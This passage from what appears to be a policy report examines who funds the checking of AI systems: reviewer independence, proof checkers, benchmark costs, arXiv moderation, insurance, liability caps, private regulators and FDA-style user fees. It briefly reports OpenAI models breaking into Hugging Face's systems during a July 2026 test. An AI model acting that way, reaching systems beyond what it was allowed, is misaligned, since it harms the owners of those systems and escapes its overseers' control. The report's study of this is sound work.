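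Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of code, of which 100 are faulty. A reviewer that misses one fault in ten lets 10 faulty pieces through. A second reviewer with the same miss rate, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, would cut that to 1. But a reviewer with the same blind spots as the system that wrote the code might miss 80 of the 100 faults, and adding another copy of it would cost more and catch nothing new. A manager who sees only that the good reviewer reported 90 faults and the bad one reported 20 may conclude that the bad one was checking better code.

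To represent this problem, Catalini and colleagues multiply the rate at which AI systems drift from what people want by a "correlation penalty". They assume the penalty is much greater than one but do not estimate it from data, and it could range from small to ruinous depending on the pair of models.

A company can make its checks more independent by using a reviewer model from another developer, trained on different data, or by running the code instead of having a second model read it. A proof checker is even more independent because it applies fixed rules and has no trained model that could share the first model's errors.

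A company can also measure independence. In the example, about 1 percent of the 910 pieces of code the good reviewer approves are faulty, compared with about 8 percent of the 980 the bad one approves. If experts re-examined a random sample of 200 approved pieces, they would expect to find two faulty ones if the reviewer was good and 16 if it was bad. At half an hour per piece and $100 an hour, checking the sample would cost $10,000.

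That cost hardly depends on how much code the AI writes, since a sample of 200 pieces gives about as good an estimate for a million as for a thousand. Catalini and colleagues regard it as a loss that growing volume forces people to check samples instead of everything. It is a loss for catching individual faults, but experts can still learn a lot in a fixed number of hours about whether an automated checker deserves trust, as long as they can recognize a fault when they see one. Sampling would not help with the market-entry plan, because even an expert has to wait a year to judge it.

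### What a proof checker leaves to people

Catalini and colleagues themselves cite mathematical proof as an example of easy verification, because people can check a proof without understanding how the AI found it. This became common practice for major results in 2026. In November, for example, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Scott Aaronson's post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

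The experts' reading served a different purpose from the certificate. A proof checker establishes that the proof supports the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If someone formalized it as "infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most two" and forgot to require that the two primes be different, any prime paired with itself would qualify. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes would then be enough to prove the formal statement. The checker would be right to accept that proof, even though it would not bring mathematicians any closer to proving the twin prime conjecture.

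Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof. A theorem that takes a few lines to state may take hundreds of pages to prove, but a reader of the formal version has to examine only those lines and the definitions they rely on. Mathematicians can reuse the definitions, so they don't have to repeat the work of getting them right in later projects.

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. The specification for a program that sorts a list is short: the output must contain the same items in ascending order. Fair screening of job applicants is harder to specify because people disagree about what it is. A proof checker can't verify that a screening program is fair until someone defines fairness in exact terms.

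### What it costs to run an evaluation

Evaluating an AI agent costs more than just grading its work, because the agent has to do the work first. *WebArena-Pro* lists the cost of running its 300 tasks with five combinations of model and agent software, excluding the cost of hosting the test websites.

| Agent software and model | Cost of 300 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent with Claude Opus 4.7 | About $800 | $2.67 |
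| OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | $689 | $2.30 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | $386 | $1.29 |
| OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro | $340 | $1.13 |
| Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol | $166 | $0.55 |

The nearly fivefold spread reflects the agent software as well as the model. An evaluator can't cut costs by picking the cheapest combination, because they need to learn about a particular system.

Other benchmarks cost similar amounts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, at about $46,000, or $190 per run. At that price, METR's 2025 budget of about $8.2 million would have paid for some 43,000 runs, and the $464,000 a year that AVERI planned to spend per employee would pay for about 2,400. For a standard benchmark, an evaluator is therefore likely to spend far more on the people who design the tests and interpret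 the results than on computing.

Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. An agent's performance varies between attempts, so Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has each agent attempt each of its 89 tasks five times. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that developers also repeat the evaluation whenever they change the model, the instructions or the surrounding software, and for every system they compare it with. If a team tested 20 versions of an agent five times each at $386 a run, it would spend $38,600. Open-ended investigations can cost more, as METR's $400,000 worth of tokens for the Hugging Face case shows.

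Evaluators can cut costs by stopping some runs early. *EarlyEval* trains a simple statistical model to predict from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed. On three benchmarks, this substantially reduced steps and tokens while preserving the agents' ranking. Such savings could help offset the growth in tokens per task, which kept benchmark costs from falling in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

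### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is useful only while it can tell models apart. In the simple model by Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, an AI system's score is

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

Bias includes the effect of training on leaked test questions. Halving the benchmark's validity doubles the noise in every score. A question adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. If every leading model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and none can answer another 5, only 15 questions distinguish between them. When the next generation solves 10 of those 15, the same test loses most of its value.

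Once AI systems do well on a benchmark, somebody has to write harder questions. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which AI systems passed the human level within eighteen months of its release. They assume that the cost of a new question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people both know a field deeply and understand where AI fails. On this account, ten thousand ordinary evaluators cannot replace a hundred excellent ones. The builder of a benchmark also captures only part of its benefit. If that part is one fifth, the builder will stop spending when another dollar would still bring society $5 of value.

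Esposito and Zhang use pay records for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance as evidence of scarcity. The records come from micro1, which recruits such professionals and supplies their labor for AI training and evaluation. micro1 benefits commercially if people believe that expert evaluators are scarce and worth paying for.

On average, the professionals earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and the scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50 percent more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for tasks in the top quarter of difficulty than for tasks in the bottom quarter. Most of this gap remained when Esposito and Zhang also adjusted for how long the tasks took.

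The figures support the claim that difficult evaluation work pays more. They are much weaker evidence that the cost of tests keeps rising as AI improves, because they compare different tasks rather than track the price of the same kind of work over time. They also measure the price of an hour, while a benchmark's builder needs to know the price of a finished question. The top premium would raise a doctor's usual $100 an hour to $150. Hours spent on questions that the models turn out to solve easily could raise the cost of a finished question far more, and the pay data do not capture those hours.

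The model also assumes that only better human experts can make a test harder. That is plausible for law and medicine, where specialists may have to debate the right answer to a difficult case, but wrong for problems whose answers are easy to check. Anyone can make a factoring problem harder by choosing larger primes, and can grade the answer with one multiplication. Similarly, a proof checker can grade a solution to an open problem in mathematics, even though no expert knew the solution in advance. For skills like these, harder tests need not cost much more to produce.

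### Where people still do the checking

arXiv, the world's largest server for preprints (papers that researchers share before formal publication), relies on volunteers to screen what people submit. The moderators check whether a paper meets basic scholarly standards, which is much less than checking whether it is right. Submissions doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and the September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. On October 1 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time.

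AI has made papers easier to produce, but volunteer hours for checking them have not kept up. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The moderators are unpaid, so the shortage leads to delays and rationing instead of a higher price. Open-source maintainers face a similar flood of reports.

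Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the cap's first month. The total can still rise under a limit on each author if the number of authors grows. Avasthi (2026) criticizes arXiv for letting human bandwidth determine how much science enters the record each month, and points out that even rejected papers count towards an author's limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The cap is good evidence of what volunteers could handle in 2026, but not of how much of the screening AI could take over.

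Companies that pay their reviewers have run into a similar limit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, using records from the analytics company Jellyfish. They compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. After firms introduced AI agents, engineers added 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more changes for review. But the number of finished software tasks showed no statistically significant increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent.

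Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Automated tests are widely available in software, so this suggests that tests alone won't keep the cost of checking low. But firms were still adapting to the tools when the data ended in March 2026. If they learn to let AI reviewers approve routine changes, more of the extra code might reach customers.

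In a well-known experiment in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of their tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The measured time would include any time spent checking and correcting the AI's work, so the result suggested that this work could take more time than the AI saved.

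That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks for that reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this problem worse.

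The follow-up also shows that an evaluation can become more expensive as AI improves, because evaluators have to pay people more to work without the tools as they become more useful. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning the model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what participants with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Their task was to make a program run faster, which they could test by running it. The speed-up may be smaller for work whose quality takes longer to judge.

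### Which checks are getting cheaper

The cost of a check depends largely on how often an expert has to take part. For some checks, people set the standard once and machines apply it many times. For others, people have to judge every case or wait to see what happens.

| Kind of check | Cost of one more check | What still takes people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Computing time | Confirming that the formal statement is the intended one |
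| Automated test of code | Computing time | Deciding what the code should do |
| AI grading against a rubric | About a cent per task in *WebArena-Pro* | Writing the rubric and re-examining a sample of grades |
| Running an agent benchmark | Roughly $0.50 to $3 per task in *WebArena-Pro* | Designing tasks and interpreting results |
| Writing hard questions in law or medicine | Expert pay, at a premium | Nearly all of the work |
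| Trials with human participants | Participants' pay | Nearly all of the work |
| Judging long-term advice or safeguards | Months or years of waiting | Following the outcome and working out its cause |

Formal proofs, automated tests and AI grading are getting cheap, and they mostly need upfront funding for standards that everyone can use. A single run of an agent benchmark is affordable, but the total cost depends on how many systems evaluators test and how often. New expert questions and human trials need new funding each time, and AI has so far reduced their cost less.

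Much of oversight consists of slow, expensive checks. AI can help a regulator search a developer's records for warning signs, and these searches will probably keep getting cheaper. But a regulator who approves safeguards against a rare accident may not learn for years whether they were good enough, and more computing power does little to shorten the wait.

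## The view that customers, insurers and liability law will pay

Some economists and lawyers expect companies that buy protection against mistakes to fund much of the checking that AI needs. For example, a company that cannot wait a year to find out whether its market-entry plan was sound can pay someone to check the plan and to compensate it if a mistake in the plan loses it money. They expect customers to pay for such guarantees and insurers to inspect AI systems before covering them. They also expect liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, to give companies a reason to want both guarantees and insurance.

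### Selling a guarantee

Catalini and colleagues expect verification to stay expensive, and they predict that companies able to guarantee their answers will profit from this. Once competition has pushed the price of a passable answer down to the cost of computing, a guarantee will still be scarce. AI companies will therefore compete on their capacity to underwrite, which means taking on someone else's risk for a price. To do this, a company needs enough capital to pay claims and good enough records of past failures to find mistakes cheaply. It would charge for each use of its AI, plus a premium that is higher for tasks that are harder to verify.

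An AI service might prepare a set of accounts for 10 cents. If one set in 1,000 contains an error that costs the client $5,000, the expected loss is $5 per set. Spending $1 on checks that catch 80 percent of the errors cuts the expected loss to $1. The service can then prepare, check and guarantee the accounts for $2.10, while a rival that skips the checks would need at least $5.10 to offer the same guarantee. Without guarantees, the service would have to charge $1.10 against the rival's 10 cents, and a client who couldn't tell their work apart would choose the cheaper one. Guarantees let the client reward good checking without understanding it, provided the seller can pay the claims.

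Guarantees like this already exist. The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors, raised $15 million in 2025 to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent. It had first earned certification under the Underwriting Company's standard, AIUC-1, in a process that included simulated attacks and gave insurers an estimate of the risk. Catalini and colleagues predict that conventional insurers will need a partner that can observe how a customer's AI behaves, because they cannot do so themselves, or else the AI platforms will insure customers directly. They see the ElevenLabs deal as an early example.

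Companies say they want such cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six large markets. More than 90 percent saw a need for cover tailored to AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. They may be less willing to pay that much when they actually buy a policy.

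### Private regulators with public licences

A guarantee protects the customer who buys it, but an AI system may also harm other people. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would protect them by making companies buy regulation. They argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that letting the industry write them leaves private companies making value judgments that belong to the public. Under their proposal, the government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank may approve. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome, and every bank would have to hire a licensed regulator.

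A private regulator might require the bank to let the regulator's software sample transactions automatically. The government would audit the regulators, and competition would give them a reason to develop better and cheaper methods. The regulated companies would pay for all this through fees.

The scheme depends on the government's ability to observe outcomes. Fraud is easy to observe because a bank handles thousands of transactions, but disasters are rare. If one private regulator kept the annual chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and another let it reach 1 percent, the first would have a 99 percent chance of a clean record over ten years and the second a 90 percent chance, so their records would probably look identical. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires the technical expertise it supposedly lacks.

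Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent checks on AI, promotes a version of this scheme. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's head, Freedman, describes several licensed "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, competing to verify developers' systems. The IVOs, not the developers, would design and run the tests. Hadfield and Freedman expect much of the demand to come from existing law. A developer that has submitted to verification is in a stronger position if it is sued. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Insurers could also charge verified developers less, and governments could refuse to buy unverified systems.

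If the presumption cut a developer's expected damages from $50 million to $20 million, the developer would pay up to $30 million for verification. But a lenient verifier would provide the same legal protection as a strict one, so the public would depend on the government to withdraw licences from lenient verifiers.

American lawmakers took up the idea in several forms in 2026, but most of their measures do not require anyone to pay. The exception is an Illinois law signed on July 6, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance (Wilson Sonsini 2026). Most of its provisions take effect in January 2027. Later in July, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law to require third-party audits.

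California's SB 813 directs the state to set up a framework for designating independent verification organizations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it along with a bill creating a register of AI auditors, but CIO Dive describes compulsory audits as a possible later step. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments.

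Other states have gone less far. Fathom announced that Connecticut's General Assembly had passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program. In April, Virginia's governor signed a law that only orders a study, though Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the first to advance the IVO framework. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a legislative commission until November 1 to report on the framework's cost and, if it recommended a framework, on whether the state could license IVOs.

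Two federal proposals would go further. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would also give CAISI more money, would require large developers to hire federally licensed IVOs for audits. Fathom says the FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and hold both them and the AI companies to a single standard, which is whether they adequately mitigate catastrophic risk.

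### How much checking a liable company chooses

Catalini and colleagues do not expect the market to provide enough checking without help, and their own model shows why. Each deployer, a company that puts AI agents to work, chooses how much effort to spend on checking. That effort also benefits other deployers, because it produces tools, legal precedents and knowledge about failures. But a deployer pays the full cost of its checking and bears only a fraction of the social loss from failures. Writing that fraction as ϑ (theta), the deployer adds effort until

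marginal cost of checking = ϑ × harm prevented by one more unit of checking

A planner who cared about everyone's losses would set ϑ to 1. Any smaller fraction leads to less checking than society needs.

Suppose v units of checking cost v²/2, so the marginal cost is v, and each unit prevents harm worth 10. The planner counts all the harm and chooses v = 10. A company that bears 20 percent of the harm saves only 2 per unit, so it chooses v = 2.

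| Share of harm the company bears | Checking chosen | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

At 20 percent, society gets about a third of the possible net benefit. Raising the share from 20 to 50 percent adds 19.5, while raising it from 50 to 100 percent adds only 12.5. The first increases do the most good, so even imperfect liability is worth having.

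Catalini and colleagues assume a continuum of deployers, which means infinitely many, each too small to affect the total amount of checking. Losses in the model depend on that total, so if each deployer paid 20 percent of the economy's losses, its own checking would not change its bill, and it would choose zero units of checking instead of 2. It would choose 2 only if it had to pay 20 percent of the harm caused by its own missing checking, which in the example is a charge of 2 for every unit it leaves out. Courts can impose such a charge only if they can trace harm to the company responsible.

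Sharing losses would encourage some checking if there were only a few companies. Five equal companies that split all losses evenly would each bear 20 percent of the harm they failed to prevent, so each would choose a checking level of 2. With a hundred companies, each would bear 1 percent and do almost no checking.

Even if every harm could be traced perfectly, liability would still lead to too little safety effort. Suppose 6 of the 10 units of harm come from the company's own systems and 4 come from other companies' systems that its discoveries would have made safer. Courts do not normally make a company pay for accidents at other companies that its unpublished research might have prevented. Full liability for its own accidents would therefore lead it to choose an effort level of 6 instead of 10, leaving out the effort that produces knowledge for others. LawAI makes the same point about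 developers' safety research.

### What insurers cover in 2026

An insurer could raise the fraction by inspecting its customers and charging careless ones more. Specialist insurers have begun to do so on a small scale. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system exceeds it. Armilla covers poor performance, false output and regulatory violations for up to $25 million per customer, and the AI Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million, according to CSIS. Testudo, which covers lawsuits over generative AI, has raised its limit to $9.25 million with support from the insurers Atrium and QBE, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. An AXA XL policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

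Conventional insurers are preparing to withdraw cover for AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, has published AI exclusions that they can add to their policies. One removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests, according to CSIS. The filers include AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover on a plaintiff's allegation alone.

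Insurers allowed to exclude AI from their coverage might not do so, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Brokers are also resisting broad exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

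For now, most cover is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. The AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI-specific insurance, led a July report with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider warnings about this exposure overblown and part of a push to sell new products.

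Silent cover may compensate a victim, but it doesn't fund any checking, because careful and careless companies pay the same premium. An exclusion removes the insurer's reason to inspect a company's AI, but it leaves the loss with the company, so a company rich enough to pay has more reason to check its systems than under silent cover. Only a policy that explicitly covers AI, at a price based on inspection, creates a paying customer for the inspector. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some insurers, including CFC, are adding explicit AI wording to existing policies.

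Insurers have trouble setting that price because they often do not know whether a customer uses AI, and past losses vary too widely to offer much guidance. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what. The market route therefore needs some government action before it can start.

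### Whether insurers pay for safety research

Insurers have paid for research that benefits everyone. According to CSIS, fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments usually adopt the model safety codes that it and a similar body write. Car insurers also helped fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959. Carmakers have long designed vehicles with its crash-test ratings in mind, so drivers who never bought a policy from those insurers have safer cars too.

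An insurer has more reason to fund safety research than any one of its customers does, because it saves money whenever any of them avoids an accident. Suppose a $10 million program would prevent $40 million in claims across an industry. An insurer with 10 percent of the market would save only $4 million, so it would not fund the program, but one with 30 percent would save $12 million and would fund it. An association of all the insurers could share the cost, for a net saving of $30 million. LawAI concludes that insurers are often better placed than others to provide what are essentially public goods.

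This reasoning is weaker for AI at present. Insurers face few AI claims, so reducing them would save little, and competition will eventually force insurers to pass those savings on to customers through lower premiums. Policy limits matter even more, because an insurer that owes at most $50 million gains nothing from research that reduces a loss from $1 billion to $100 million.

Cyber insurance is also a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped finance criminals by routinely reimbursing ransom payments. CSIS blames the lack of shared incident data and of tools for inspecting customers' security, and thinks AI insurance could do better if somebody built these first. But cyber insurance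 took about twenty years to mature even as a commercial product.

The Underwriting Company's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues more hopefully that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates on incident data, standards, monitoring and other infrastructure. Insurers would then face a free-rider problem of their own, since each would prefer its rivals to pay for the shared data. Fire and car insurers overcame this problem, but the buildings and vehicles they insured changed much more slowly than AI does.

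### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

No company can lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a system with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the developer's is only $10 million, so the developer would spend at most $10 million a year to remove the risk. Its ϑ for this risk is 0.01, however strict the law is. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay the full damages a court orders.

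Contracts can lower the fraction further. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid during the previous year, according to CSIS, and other developers offer similar terms. A customer that paid $100,000 in that year and lost $5 million could recover at most 2 percent of the loss. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers protect customers against claims.

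Third parties have not agreed to these caps and can still sue, but they may have little bargaining power. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

The leading developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so they can pay damages for quite large harms. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Insurance adds little at this level, since OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks is reportedly only about $300 million. Supporters of liability have proposed several ways to handle a catastrophe that would cost more than even the richest developer owns.

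The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. If the developer in the example had to buy $20 billion of cover, at a premium that tracked the risk, its annual stake in preventing the disaster would rise from $10 million to about $210 million, which is still only a fifth of the social loss. Insurers do not offer anything like $20 billion of cover for AI, so requiring it would amount to a ban, which would not fund any checking. Catalini and colleagues favour financial guarantees in proportion to potential harm, but they concede that private capital may be unable to insure the systemic effects of near-human-level AI.

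**Mutual pools.** Afroze proposes a mutual insurer for AI agents, modeled on the protection and indemnity clubs through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855. AI companies know more about the technology than an outside insurer, and they would have a financial reason to turn away careless members. But if five members shared all losses equally, each would bear only 20 percent of the harm it caused, as in the checking model, so each member's dues would have to depend on its own conduct. A pool's capital is also limited, and five developers worth $1 billion each could not pay for a $100 billion disaster.

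Governments have provided a backstop when private insurers refused to cover extreme losses. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism pool in 1993. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI, but warns against copying the nuclear scheme. America's roughly one hundred commercial reactors stand at known sites under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, and a single flaw could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. A backstop would compensate victims and might persuade private insurers to cover smaller losses. But it would not make developers more careful about the largest losses unless the state charged them according to the risk, and if it were free, taxpayers would bear that risk.

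*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to cover catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. For example, after a small accident, a court could charge the developer for the disaster that the same conduct could have caused. If an unsafe practice had a 10 percent annual chance of a minor accident and a 0.01 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss from the disaster would be $10 million a year. Adding $100 million to the damages for each minor accident would cover that expected loss, and the developer would pay while it still had the money. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and some disasters may come without a minor accident first.

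### The checks a paying buyer will fund

The market route works best when the customer is identifiable, failures can be recognized fairly soon, and the seller can afford to cover the loss. AI bookkeeping and customer-service agents meet these conditions, so their customers and insurers have good reasons to pay for audits, certification tests and continuous monitoring. Requiring developers to buy audits, as in Illinois, can fund audits that their customers would never order. Neither customers nor insurers will spend much to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

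Even supporters of this route ask governments to pay for shared knowledge. CSIS wants NIST to run a national database of AI incidents, since insurers cannot set prices without one. Catalini and colleagues want public money for open benchmarks, records of real outcomes and independent experts who attack AI systems to find their faults. They also advise companies to treat their records of failures as a competitive advantage, although they recognize that other companies will then repeat the same errors. An underwriter that knows about failures its rivals haven't seen can offer cheaper guarantees, and it would lose that advantage if it published its records.

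## The view that governments should pay, through taxes, fees or levies

When customers and insurers will not pay for safety work, governments can, because they can compel people to contribute. In the test-suite example, a law that charged each of the twenty developers $500,000 would end free riding, and the suite would get built. An industry association could ask its members for the same fee, but a developer could leave to avoid paying it.

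A government that charges every developer doesn't need to know what the suite is worth to each one, only that the total exceeds $10 million. But some developers may end up worse off. One that valued the suite at $100,000 would lose $400,000, and if officials misjudged the total, they could make the whole industry pay for a suite that isn't worth its cost.

Governments have four main ways to raise the money.

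| Instrument | Who pays | What the government charges | Who spends the money | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The public | Wages, spending and profits | Agencies with budgets from the legislature | Work and investment across the economy |
| Regulatory fee | Companies under the regulator | Applications, licences or hours of review | The regulator | Entry by small companies and new products |
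| Industry levy | AI developers | A share of revenue or investment | An independent fund or an agency | AI prices or investment, slightly at low rates |
| Compute or token tax | Owners of chips or buyers of AI output | Computing power or output | The treasury, unless a law earmarks the money | Investment in AI or use of it |

### General taxation

Taxpayers already fund CAISI and AISI. General taxation suits safety work that protects everyone, and it lets an agency give the results away, as Hotelling wanted. The drawback of taxation is the distortion Bergstrom described.

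Fox proposes a much larger sum, a government-backed Global Alignment Fund. Eleven countries with AI safety institutes, whose combined GDP is about $60 trillion, would add 1 percent of their public research budgets. Fox assumes that governments provide about a fifth of all research spending. If research spending averages 3 percent of GDP, the fund would receive

$60 trillion × 3% × 20% × 1% = $3.6 billion a year

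That is nine times Fox's upper estimate of what the world was spending on alignment in early 2025. The fund could run a joint international laboratory or give money to separate projects. Fox concedes that alignment may be unsolvable, but thinks governments would benefit even from learning this.

Charging the whole public is harder to defend when a few companies create much of the risk and earn the profits. Regulators in other industries often charge the companies they supervise instead.

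### How the US drug regulator charges companies

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies "user fees" to help pay for its reviews of new drugs. A company pays once when it applies for approval and then every year for each approved product. For fiscal 2027, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists an application fee of $4,600,753 if the review requires clinical data, half as much if it doesn't, and an annual fee of $416,857 per product. The FDA sets a revenue target and then divides it among the payers it expects. The target for fiscal 2027 is $1.515 billion before adjustments, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

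Annual fees supply 80 percent of the target, so a year with few applications has a limited effect on the budget. The FDA exempts many drugs for rare diseases, and a small company can get a waiver for its first application. In fiscal 2025 companies paid for the equivalent of 68 full applications, and another 51 were free. The main distortion from a large fixed fee is that it keeps out applicants who can't afford it, and these exemptions reduce that problem.

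In fiscal 2025, the FDA spent $1.360 billion from fees and $399 million from taxpayers on drug review, which supported 5,153 full-time positions, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees therefore covered 77 percent of the cost. In fiscal 1993 they covered only 7 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024).

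Two rules limit the companies' influence over how the FDA uses their money. The agency pools the fees, so no company pays its own reviewers. It may also spend the fees only if it spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, so Congress can't replace public funding entirely with fees. But the minimum is the amount the FDA spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation, which came to $288 million in fiscal 2025. The program has grown much faster than inflation, so the companies' share of its funding has risen even though the FDA has followed the rule.

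In exchange for the fees, the FDA commits to performance goals, such as completing a review within a set time. It negotiates the goals with the industry every five years. Patients' groups and academics can comment, but the Congressional Research Service found that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

### Faster reviews and later safety problems

Companies agreed to pay because reviews were slow. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes long backlogs and unpredictable timelines before 1992, and the FDA says the fees played an important role in speeding up approvals. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The same law brought in money, staff and deadlines,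 so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Safety is more contested. The Government Accountability Office found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, about 3.5 percent of the drugs approved from 1993 to 2000, compared with 3.1 percent of those approved in the previous eight years. Withdrawals are so rare that a difference of one or two would have changed the result.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals bunched up just before the agency's deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the study's data. Even if the finding is right, it is evidence against hard deadlines more than against fees, since a government could charge companies without promising a decision by a certain date.

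But companies may not accept fees unless the regulator promises quick reviews. Some critics also worry that relying on the industry's money makes the FDA's scientists less impartial, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to work quickly, because a developer loses sales every week it waits to release a model.

### How the US nuclear regulator recovers its costs

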